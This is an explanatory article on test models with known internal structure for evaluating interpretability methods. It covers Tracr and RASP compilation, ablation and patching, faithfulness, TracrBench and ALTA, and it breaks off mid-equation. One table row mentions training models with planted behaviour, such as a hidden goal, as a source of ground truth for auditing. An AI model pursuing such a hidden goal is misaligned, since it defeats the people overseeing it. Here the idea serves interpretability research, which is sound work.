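# Test models with known structure, and the compilers that build them, for evaluating interpretability methods

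## Why does testing an interpretability method require a model whose workings are known?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs, by studying the numbers inside the network as well as its answers. Each of the field's many methods produces a claim of roughly the form "this part does that job". These claims are hard to check because an ordinary trained network comes with no record of what its parts do. Engineers choose how it trains, but an automatic search sets its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

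Test models with known structure are networks, mostly small, that researchers have built or trained so that they know beforehand how the network computes. The correct account of those workings is called the ground truth. A researcher can run an interpretability method on such a model and compare the result with the ground truth to see how much the method got right. Most of these models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

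### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts a running total at the token's position, the residual stream. Every later part of the model reads from the stream and adds something to it, and nothing erases what is already there, which is why Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer turns the stream h into

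h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h′ + MLP(h′).

The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier parts have written. Because it is a sum, one can examine what each part contributed.

The model's components are its attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and converts the products into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and writes the result into the stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a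 second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The units in the middle of the block are its neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

The stream carries features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the values its components take for a given input). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that turning the feature up or down should change the associated behaviour.

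Single neurons in a model often respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, a reading along the second direction gives −0.5 instead of 0, and a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 removes the error. When the first two are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. It is still a hypothesis about large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can also respond to several unrelated features in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

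A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences and which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in a two-layer model. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D" again. At each position, an attention head in the first layer writes the previous token's identity into the residual stream, so the position of "urs" records that "D" came before it. At the second "D", a head in the second layer uses that record to attend to "urs" and raises the logit for "urs".

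### Ablation, patching and interchange

Observing a model's activations reveals correlations, so researchers test for causal dependence by changing an activation and running the rest of the model as usual. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains this family of techniques with two prompts, "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is", which a competent model completes with "Paris" and "Rome".

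The bluntest technique is ablation. The researcher runs the France prompt but replaces the activation of one attention head with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its value from another prompt. If "Paris" is no longer the top prediction, the head mattered. The choice of replacement also affects the result, because a network may fail simply because it receives values that never occurred in training. Zeros carry the most risk of this. Averages are usually safer, but if a component's activations lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where no real activation falls. A value from another prompt is at least one that the component does produce.

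In activation patching, the researcher runs both prompts and stores all activations, then reruns one prompt with a single activation taken from the other. Putting a head's France activation into the Italy run tests whether that head is enough to bring back "Paris", and the reverse swap tests whether the model can do without the head's original activation. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit, so that the effect of a component that merely raises both cancels out.

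An interchange intervention uses the same swap for a more demanding test. In the notation of *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), it takes a model, a base input, a source input and a chosen part, and returns the output on the base input when that part has the activation it would have had on the source input. The researcher performs the same swap in a hypothesised algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head passes on the name of the country and later layers look up the fact. The base input is "The capital city of France is" and the source input is "The main language of Italy is". If the hypothesis holds, the patched model should answer "Rome", which is not the right answer to either prompt. If the head passes on a finished answer instead, the output should shift towards "Italian". In either case, an ablation would have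 shown only that the head matters.

### What faithfulness leaves open

The usual measure for a whole circuit is faithfulness, which is how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. It is often calculated as the average score with only the circuit intact divided by the full model's average score. If the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" in the full model and 3 higher with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.75. Barez and colleagues describe a stricter usage, in which a faithful circuit must also be necessary, so that removing it destroys the behaviour. They say that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

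Even a perfect score would not settle the matter, as a network with four hidden units shows. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether they differ (the XOR function). Unit A is on when at least one input is 1, and unit B is on when both are. Unit C is on when only the first input is 1, and unit D when only the second is. The output unit computes A − B + C + D and outputs "yes" when the total exceeds 0.5.

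| Inputs | A | B | C | D | Full total | A and B only | C and D only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair, A and B or C and D, still answers every case correctly when the other is set to zero. A researcher who finds A and B will report that the network computes "at least one, but not both", while one who finds C and D will report "only the first, or only the second". These are different algorithms in different places, and both have perfect faithfulness, but neither report is correct because the network runs both side by side. Necessity tests do not help much, because removing either pair alone changes no answer, so each looks dispensable.

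Networks trained in the ordinary way behave similarly to this contrived example. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports 85 error-free circuits in one small network trained on XOR.

An explanation that predicts the right outputs but describes the wrong mechanism can mislead people who act on it. In the four-unit network, someone who deleted A and B to remove the ability, trusting the first report, would find the ability intact. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view on which an explanation need only predict what the model does and allow people to control it, which is a fair standard for some purposes. But Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most needed for jobs such as showing that a model lacks a capability and giving guarantees beyond the inputs already tested. In those jobs, the failure to worry about is an explanation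 that gets the outputs right and the mechanism wrong.

There is evidence that such failures happen outside toy cases. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists redundant pathways that take over when a researcher ablates the main one. It also cites work in which automated labelling produced sensible-looking descriptions of features in randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing to describe. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. It also reports that, on a well-studied task where a model must work out who received something in a sentence about two people, different combinations of method and metric each found a different, incomplete set of the attention heads involved.

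But researchers had found "the whole circuit" in that comparison by hand, in a trained model. Gupta and colleagues consider such human-curated circuits laborious to produce and possibly unreliable as a standard. A second difficulty is that automatic methods often search for the subset of components that scores best on faithfulness or a similar measure, so grading them by faithfulness afterwards mostly measures how well the search went. A validation procedure has to tell true circuits from false ones, and nobody can check that it does so on models whose true circuits are unknown.

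### The parts of a benchmark, and a first attempt with images

Any benchmark of this sort consists of a model, a ground truth and a scoring rule. The ground truth has to be in the same terms as the method's output: a method that returns connections between components needs a list of the true connections, and a method that returns directions needs the true directions. The simplest scoring rules are precision, the share of returned items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the method returned. On the four-unit network, a method that returns A and B has a faithfulness of 100 per cent, a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent. Only the last number exposes the missing half, and nobody can compute it without the ground truth. (Recall alone is no good either, since a method that returns everything gets full marks.)

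Researchers in image classification reached this point before the transformer work began. They were studying feature attribution methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance to the classifier's decision. The scores are often drawn as a heat map called a saliency map. These maps can look convincing without reflecting what the classifier has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised the parameters of trained networks and found that some methods still produced maps visually identical to the originals.

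Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, responded with images whose contents they controlled. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields, making 100,000 images that covered every pairing of ten objects and ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91 per cent to 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly. Object pixels must therefore matter more to the first network than to the second, and a sound attribution method should reflect that. Several methods tended to give high scores to features that mattered little, and the ranking of methods changed with the metric. The ground truth is only relative, because Yang and Kim knew which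 network depended more on the objects but not how much either network depended on them.

Researchers can be wrong about which features a model uses even when they design its training data. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues used a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background matched the label perfectly, and argued that a correct attribution should fall only on the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on those pictures and found that it did well on the background alone and equally well on the animal alone. The model could use the background, but the design did not ensure that it used nothing else.

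Zhou and colleagues addressed this by training networks on images in which only a known feature could predict the label. They took photographs of easily confused bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every image in one of the two new classes. Because the bird carries no information about the label, a network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of only 50 per cent, and one that scores above 95 per cent must be relying on it. Of 100 networks, 70 passed that threshold. For these, nearly all the attribution should lie inside the altered region, but no method consistently achieved this. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69 per cent of its attribution there when the region covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. Zhou and colleagues also noted that a network may legitimately base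 a decision on the absence of a mark, so the correct region has to include every place where a mark could have been. *AttributionLab* (2023) later applied the idea in a fully synthetic setting, as a laboratory check before deployment.

### Four sources of ground truth

Changing labels and pixels can establish which part of the input matters, but it does not determine what happens inside the network, which is what a claim about a circuit or a feature describes. Researchers have four ways of getting a ground truth for the network's internals.

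| Source | What the researcher does | What the researcher then knows |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled weights | Writes a program and lets a compiler turn it into weights, with no training | The whole computation, step by step |
| Constrained training | Chooses a circuit and trains a network under penalties for departing from it | Which components carry out which step, as far as the training succeeded |
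| Synthetic activations | Generates vectors as sums of a few chosen directions, often without any network | The true features, but no computation that uses them |
| Planted behaviour | Trains a larger model to do one particular thing, such as pursue a hidden goal | What the model does and which training caused it, but not which components are responsible |

The more a test model resembles a real system, the less certain we generally are of how it works. Compiled models, such as those that *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) produces from short programs, leave the least doubt about the right answer. But their weights are mostly zero and they have no superposition, so a method could do well on them for reasons that would not carry over to ordinary models. Constrained training, the approach behind the 86 transformers of InterpBench, gives more ordinary-looking weights, but someone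 then has to verify that the network follows the circuit it was supposed to learn. Synthetic activations can contain as much superposition as the experimenter likes, because they can be built from more directions than dimensions. They suit methods that look for features, but they cannot test a claim about circuits because they contain no circuit. Planting a behaviour works in models of realistic size but gives a coarser test, because a method can identify the hidden goal and still be wrong about how the model pursues it.

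## How does a compiler turn a program into a transformer?

A compiler usually translates a human-readable program into instructions that a machine can run. For a compiled model, the machine is a transformer and the instructions are its weights. This works only if every operation in the programming language has a counterpart in the architecture. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing).

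### RASP

The basic unit of RASP is the sequence operation, or s-op, which takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length. Two built-in s-ops are `tokens`, which returns the input itself, and `indices`, which returns the positions counted from zero. On "hello" they give [h, e, l, l, o] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. Since an s-op has one value at each position, it corresponds to something a transformer would keep in its residual stream.

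A programmer builds new s-ops from old ones in two ways. The first is an elementwise operation, which applies the same function at every position, so `3 * indices` on "hello" gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. It corresponds to the transformer's MLP block, which also works on one position at a time. RASP puts no real limit on these functions, because an MLP with enough neurons can approximate almost any function.

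Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together do the job of an attention head by moving information between positions. `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries under a yes-or-no condition and returns a selector, a grid that marks the keys meeting the condition for each query. `aggregate` then averages another sequence over the marked positions. Lindner and colleagues give an example for the input "abc". The keys are the indices 0, 1 and 2, the queries are the constants 1, 0 and 2, and the condition is that the key is smaller than the query. The values to average are 10, 20 and 30.

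| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Result of `aggregate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Query 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Only the key 0 is smaller than 1, so the first row has one mark and the average is 10. No key is smaller than 0, so the second row is empty and `aggregate` returns its default value, 0. Both 0 and 1 are smaller than 2, so the third result is the average of 10 and 20. Each row corresponds to a head's attention weights at one position, with the weight shared equally among the marked keys.

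A third operation, `selector_width`, counts the marks in each row. If the condition is that two tokens are equal, this gives the number of times each token occurs, which is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] for "hello".

RASP also excludes operations that a transformer cannot perform. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A selector's condition can depend on only one pair of positions at a time, because attention compares one query with one key. Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs. Their software could turn a program into a plan for an architecture, but it did not produce the weights. Two years later, Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, which generates them.

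### Tracr's six steps

The main example in the Tracr paper is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position, it computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is an elementwise operation that gives 1 for every "x" and 0 for anything else. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions. Tracr turns these lines into weights as follows.

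1. It traces the program into a graph that records which operation depends on which. The graph starts from `tokens` and `indices` and ends at the output.
2. It works out which values each s-op can take. There are finitely many, because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length of the input and nothing in a program is random. With at most three tokens, for example, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr sometimes includes a value that never occurs, but it never misses one that does.
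3. It translates each operation separately into a piece of a transformer, using a library of hand-designed blocks. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, and a `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, and each block has to come after the ones whose results it needs. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the result is always correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary.
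5. It constructs the model by giving every s-op its own dimensions in the residual stream and stacking the blocks in order.
6. It assembles the weight matrices. This means merging blocks that share a layer, splitting each head into its query, key, value and output matrices, and adjusting the shapes to fit a standard transformer.

Until the last step, the model exists in an intermediate language called Craft, which Lindner and colleagues liken to assembly language. Only step 6 depends on a particular implementation of the transformer. In Craft, the dimensions of the residual stream have names, so a designer can specify a block that reads `tokens:x` and writes `is_x` without knowing which matrix entries this will involve. The names also make the finished model useful as a test, because a researcher can use them to see what every dimension holds and which line of the program every block carries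 out.

Tracr writes a categorical variable into the residual stream as a one-hot code, with one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0. It writes a numerical variable as a number in a single dimension. Tracr reserves these dimensions for that variable in every layer, even if only one layer reads them. The subspaces of different variables are therefore orthogonal, so writing one variable cannot change another.

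One-hot codes make it easy to write down an MLP block that works as a lookup table. The block has one neuron for each possible input value. Each neuron switches on when its value's dimension is 1, and its outgoing weights write the matching output. With two inputs, the block has one neuron for each pair of values, so two variables with ten values each need 100 neurons. Each neuron can detect its pair by adding the two dimensions and subtracting 1, which gives a positive number only if both are 1. For numerical inputs, the block instead divides the range into intervals around the values found in step 2 and assigns an output to each interval.

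One-hot vectors also make attention heads easier to construct. A head scores a query against a key by multiplying the query vector, a matrix and the key vector. If both vectors are one-hot, the product is a single entry of the matrix, so Tracr can write a 1 wherever the selector's condition holds and a 0 elsewhere. By default, it then multiplies every score by 100. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A position with a score of 100 therefore gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of one with a score of 0, and the selected positions share almost all the attention equally.

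### Counting "x" in "xacx"

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them describe the input: they record which token is at a position, which position it is, and a constant 1 that later blocks use to add fixed amounts. The other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and they start at zero. The table follows the input "xacx" through the network. (A start token precedes the four letters, but its column is left out.)

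| Stage | What it writes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Token, position and constant | x, 0, 1 | a, 1, 1 | c, 2, 1 | x, 3, 1 |
| First attention layer | Nothing | – | – | – | – |
| First MLP layer | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second MLP layer | Nothing | – | – | – | – |

Each entry in the embedding row stands for three dimensions that hold 1. At the letter "a", these are `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and `one`, and all other dimensions are 0. Tracr's architecture always begins with attention, but this program's first operation is elementwise, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP layer then looks up each token and writes 1 into `is_x` at both occurrences of "x".

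The second attention layer computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". At "c", its head selects "x", "a" and "c" and gives each an attention weight of one third. Their `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes 1/3 into `frac_prevs`. At the last "x", it averages 1, 0, 0 and 1 and writes 1/2. The second MLP layer does nothing, and the output matrix reads the answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

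A circuit-finding method applied to this model should therefore return one MLP layer and one attention head, and leave out the two idle layers. The model can also be used to test whether a method mistakenly relies on a variable that doesn't affect the output. After the first MLP layer, both `tokens:x` and `is_x` hold 1 exactly where the letter is "x", so a classifier trained to detect the letter from the activations could rely on either. But the head averages only `is_x`, so changing `tokens:x` at that stage would not affect the output.

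### Sorting

Sorting a list without duplicates takes two rounds of attention. In the first, the program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token. This count is the token's position in the sorted list, starting from zero. In the second, the program moves each token to its position.

```
count_smaller = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
in_order = aggregate(select(count_smaller, indices, ==), tokens)
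```

On [3, 1, 2] the counts are [2, 0, 1]. The second selector looks for the token whose count is 0, then 1, then 2, and so produces [1, 2, 3]. (The paper's own version prints `<=` where `<` stands here, which would count each token as smaller than itself and put every target one place too far along.)

Attention cannot count directly, because it only takes averages. Tracr therefore implements `selector_width` with a head that attends equally to the start token and the w selected tokens, and averages a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. The head outputs x = 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer recovers w by computing 1/x − 1. For the token 3, which has two smaller tokens, the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP outputs 2. The first attention and MLP layers therefore compute the target positions, the second attention layer moves the tokens, and the second MLP layer does nothing.

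The program fails when the input contains duplicates. In [2, 1, 2], both 2s have a count of 1, so both are sent to the middle position and the last one stays empty. Weiss and colleagues broke these ties with a selector that combined several conditions using "and" and "or". Tracr does not support combining conditions this way, so Lindner and colleagues add a small multiple of each token's position to its value before sorting, which makes duplicate values different.

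### The restrictions and the reasons for them

Tracr bans combining selectors because of the way a head adds up scores. Suppose a program should select a key if condition A or condition B holds. Adding the two score matrices gives 2 where both conditions hold, 1 where only one does and 0 where neither does. After Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, a key that meets both conditions outweighs a key that meets one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so the head gives almost no weight to the second key, which it should also have selected. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside some special cases, no score matrix makes "or" work when the two conditions concern separately stored variables.

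A programmer can avoid the problem by first creating variables whose values are pairs and then writing a single condition about the pairs. But pairing multiplies the number of dimensions and requires extra MLP blocks. Tracr could do this automatically, but then a selector in the program would no longer correspond to exactly one attention head, and that correspondence is much of what a researcher wants from the model.

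Attention also requires categorical keys and queries. As the one-hot product above shows, a matrix can hold the answer for every pair of categories. If the query and key were single numbers, the matrix could do little more than multiply them, which doesn't test whether they are equal. The value that a head moves can be numerical. If it is categorical, the head must select at most one position, because the average of two different one-hot codes is not a one-hot code.

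Tracr needs the start token because a RASP selector can have an empty row, like the second row of the grid for "abc", but a real head's attention weights always add up to one. Tracr gives the start token a score of 1/2, which becomes 50 after scaling. If another token has a scaled score of 100, the start token's weight is negligible because it is smaller by a factor of e⁵⁰. If every other score is 0, the start token gets almost all the attention. Lindner and colleagues note that trained models sometimes use their first token in a similar way.

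Tracr's transformers have no layer normalisation, the step in most transformers that rescales the residual stream before a block reads it. Rescaling would change the exact values that compiled blocks rely on. Just before the second attention layer of the `frac_prevs` model, four dimensions hold 1 at each "x" (token, position, constant and `is_x`), so the vector has length 2. At the letter "a" only three do, so the length is about 1.73. Dividing each vector by its length would turn the constant 1 into 0.50 at an "x" and 0.58 at the "a".

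By default, Tracr also lets every position attend to later ones, unlike language models that generate text. A setting prevents this, but some programs then need rewriting. For example, a standard RASP program for computing the length of the input gives wrong results because early positions can no longer attend to the end of the input.

### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

| | Tracr model | Naturally trained transformer |
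|---|---|---|
| Weights | Mostly exactly zero | Rarely exactly zero |
| Features | Each in its own dimensions, with no superposition | Probably overlapping |
| Directions | Lined up with individual dimensions, so readable at a glance | Usually spread over many dimensions |
| Use of the residual stream | A variable keeps its dimensions in every layer | Later layers probably reuse space |
| Attention | Equal weights on selected positions, practically none elsewhere | Any mixture of weights |
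| Output | One definite answer at each position | A probability for every token |

Some of these differences are easier to remove than others. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream would hide the alignment with individual dimensions. Superposition is harder to introduce, and researchers have tried compressing compiled models or have instead trained networks to follow a chosen circuit. The separate subspaces result partly from RASP itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which still uses Tracr's procedure for its own models, attributes them to RASP's requirement for categorical sequences and yes-or-no attention.

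A trained network may also solve a task with a different algorithm from the compiled one. Weiss and colleagues predicted from their RASP program that a transformer would need two layers to sort, but the one-layer transformers they trained reached an average accuracy of 99.0 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for two layers. Attention in the one-layer networks was fairly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that these networks were counting how often each token appeared, which is enough for sorting when the alphabet is small. On three of their harder tasks, they also trained networks with a penalty for departing from the RASP program's attention patterns. These networks appeared to adopt the patterns and scored above 99 per cent. Without such a penalty, we can't infer how a trained sorter works from a compiled one. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat tests on compiled models as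 a minimum bar for an interpretability method.

### Writing programs in bulk: TracrBench

A good benchmark needs many compiled models, but RASP programs take a long time to write because the language lacks familiar constructs such as loops. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write the programs. They gave a version of GPT-4 descriptions of 121 simple algorithms, and it wrote correct programs for 49 of them. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

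They then set aside 20 programs as examples for the prompt and tested several language models on the other 101. GPT-4 Turbo had the best pass rate, getting 57 right with all 20 examples and up to five attempts at each task. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time when asked for ordinary Python programs that did the same jobs, so the algorithms were not the obstacle. Its successes were mostly short programs. When programs were weighted by their number of RASP functions, it scored only 0.29 out of 1.

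A program had to pass five checks to count as correct. It had to run without errors and match a handwritten Python function on 1,000 random lists of up to ten items. It then had to pass Tracr's validator, which filters out certain programs that do not convert faithfully, and compile into weights without an error. Finally, the compiled transformer had to give the same outputs as the program on the same 1,000 lists.

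A test on a thousand random lists could miss a rare mistake. If the mistake is a bug in a program that should sort lists, the compiled model still has a known mechanism, the buggy program. A mismatch between the program and the weights is more serious for a benchmark of interpretability methods, because the supposed ground truth is then wrong. The last three checks look for such mismatches. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but advise against developing methods on it, because it is small and its weights differ greatly from trained weights in sparsity and matrix rank.

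These scores are from 2024 models. By 2026, language models were writing network weights without a compiler. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that the strongest language models, given the rules of an unpublished game, can write a network that plays levels the language models have not seen. It describes the results as programs in network form. It also analyses 21 transformers that language models had written for language tasks in earlier work. Across these transformers, 99 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and 95 per cent of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

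*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that only 815 of the 20,486 weights in one game-playing network of this kind were nonzero. Such networks are as sparse as one would expect compiled models to be, but their ground truth is less certain. Tracr derives the weights from the program by fixed rules. When a language model has written the network, the researcher has at best the model's design notes, and has to check that the weights do what the notes describe.

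### Other compilers

Tracr's lookup tables grow quickly, and its programs cannot loop. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) deals with both problems in a new language and compiler. The compiler turns a program into a transformer whose layers share the same weights, so each layer repeats the same step.

Their example determines whether a list of bits has an even or odd number of ones. Every position starts with a parity bit equal to its input and a "done" flag, which is on only at the first position. In each layer, attention gives each position a copy of its left neighbour's bit and flag. If the neighbour's flag is on and the position's own flag is off, the MLP sets the position's bit to 1 if the two bits differ and to 0 if they agree, and turns on its flag. The list [1, 0, 1] becomes [1, 1, 1] after one layer and [1, 1, 0] after two. The last bit, 0, means the number of ones is even.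 The same weights work for a list of any length, provided the transformer runs for enough layers.

ALTA replaces the lookup table with a list of if-then rules, each of which takes up one neuron in the part of the MLP that applies them. To recognise 1,000 five-letter words, a block would need a table with 11,881,376 entries, one for every combination of five letters, but only 1,000 rules. Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to write a program for SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, yet the compiled transformer needs fewer than 2,000 neurons in its MLP and gets every SCAN example right. The tradeoff is that the longest examples need up to 512 layers. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) later reduced the number of weights further, for instance by storing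 a yes-or-no variable in one dimension instead of two.

Like Tracr, ALTA has no layer normalisation, uses all-or-nothing attention, and cannot express programs that output probabilities. Its programs also do not necessarily resemble what transformers learn. Transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity in the usual way failed on lists with more ones than they had seen in training. This failure is consistent with a program that counts the ones and looks up the answer, but not with the step-by-step program described above.

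Other compilers aim to support any computation. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presents PSL, a language for transformers that generate text, inspired by the condition-and-action rules of cognitive science. According to *Tracr-Injection* (2025), PSL is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation given unlimited memory and time. RASP is not Turing-complete. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes with code that turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a transformer once the user sets a limit on length. The transformer carries out the machine's steps by writing them as tokens. The code's developers tested it on small random Turing machines, checking that each transformer wrote the correct sequence.

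A transformer can also run ordinary software. In March 2026, Percepta's *Field Notes* announced a transformer that, by the company's account, executes arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. In *Loom*, a fixed block of layers runs repeatedly, and the compiled C program is stored in the data that the block updates. If the program is part of the data, the weights are the same for every program, and the ground truth about them describes a general-purpose computer. Tracr would be more useful for testing whether a method can recover a sorting circuit, because it puts the sorting itself into the weights.

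Compilers have also begun to target pretrained language models, which have the features that Tracr leaves out. *Tracr-Injection* transfers compiled algorithms into such a model by further training. The compiler in Sah's *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) uses no training. It widens the residual stream of an existing model and places an arithmetic circuit in the added dimensions. To handle normalisation, it stores a reference value next to each number. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged, and specially built MLP layers recover that ratio. Sah, an independent researcher, reports accuracies of 99.17 and 100 per cent on 1,200 six-digit problems in two models, with three and four billion parameters. If the results hold up, they show that normalisation need not rule out compiled circuits. However, the ground truth would cover only the added circuit,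 not the billions of trained weights around it.

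## Can a test model be made more realistic and still have a known circuit?

Compiled models are unrealistic partly because they give every variable its own dimensions, which wastes space. Lindner and colleagues tried to remove this waste by fitting a Tracr model's variables into a smaller residual stream, so that some would have to overlap, as features in superposition do.

### Squeezing the residual stream

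They added one matrix, W, that translates between the original stream of D dimensions and a smaller one of d dimensions. Each block of the compiled model writes to the small stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. Gradient descent adjusts W and leaves all the compiled weights alone. It minimises the average, over inputs x, of

L_out + L_layer, where L_out = loss(f(x), f̂(x)) and L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))².

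Here f(x) is the output of the compiled model and hᵢ(x) is the output of its layer i. Hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. L_out trains the compressed model to give the right answers, and L_layer trains each of its layers to match the output of the original layer. If all the layers match, the compressed model is presumably carrying out the original steps, so the ground truth still applies.

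Lindner and colleagues could compress the residual stream of `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", from 14 dimensions to 6 with practically no loss of performance. They knew what each of the original 14 dimensions represented, so they could see what the compression matrix W did with them. When they compressed the stream to 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the answer mostly got dimensions of their own, and the dimensions for letters other than "x" disappeared. The position indices overlapped, which is an example of superposition in a model whose features are all known. This overlap does little harm because each token has only one position.

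For the sorting program, by contrast, the compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the compiled model. The average cosine similarity between the two models' outputs stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Lindner and colleagues traced the mismatch to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

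Suppose the list is [3, 1, 2], so that the token 3 belongs at position 2. According to the compiler's labels, three dimensions hold 0, 0 and 1 at that token. If the compressed model instead holds something like a 2 in one dimension, scoring against the labels will penalize a method that correctly reports this and reward one that wrongly reports the one-hot code. This problem can occur even when the model's accuracy is high, and L_layer, which was meant to prevent it, only discouraged it. Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's annotations are then no longer an exact ground truth, but they also see a chance to learn which encodings networks tend to use.

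Less constrained compression, such as using a different matrix at each layer or letting other weights change, might have made the models more realistic, but it would also have given the researchers less control over the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues add that compression does not change a Tracr model's structure, and any component that was entirely zero before compression remains in the model afterwards.

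### Training a network to follow a circuit

Another way is to drop the compiled weights and train a new network, with a penalty whenever it departs from the chosen circuit. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by making interchange interventions part of the training. It needs two models. The high-level model, M_H, is the algorithm written as a graph of variables, and a Tracr model can serve as one. The low-level model, M_L, is the network in training. The researcher also chooses an alignment, Π, which assigns to each high-level variable V the components that should carry it. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues, the loss is

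Σ Loss( IntInv(M_H, b, s, V), IntInv(M_L, b, s, Π(V)) ),

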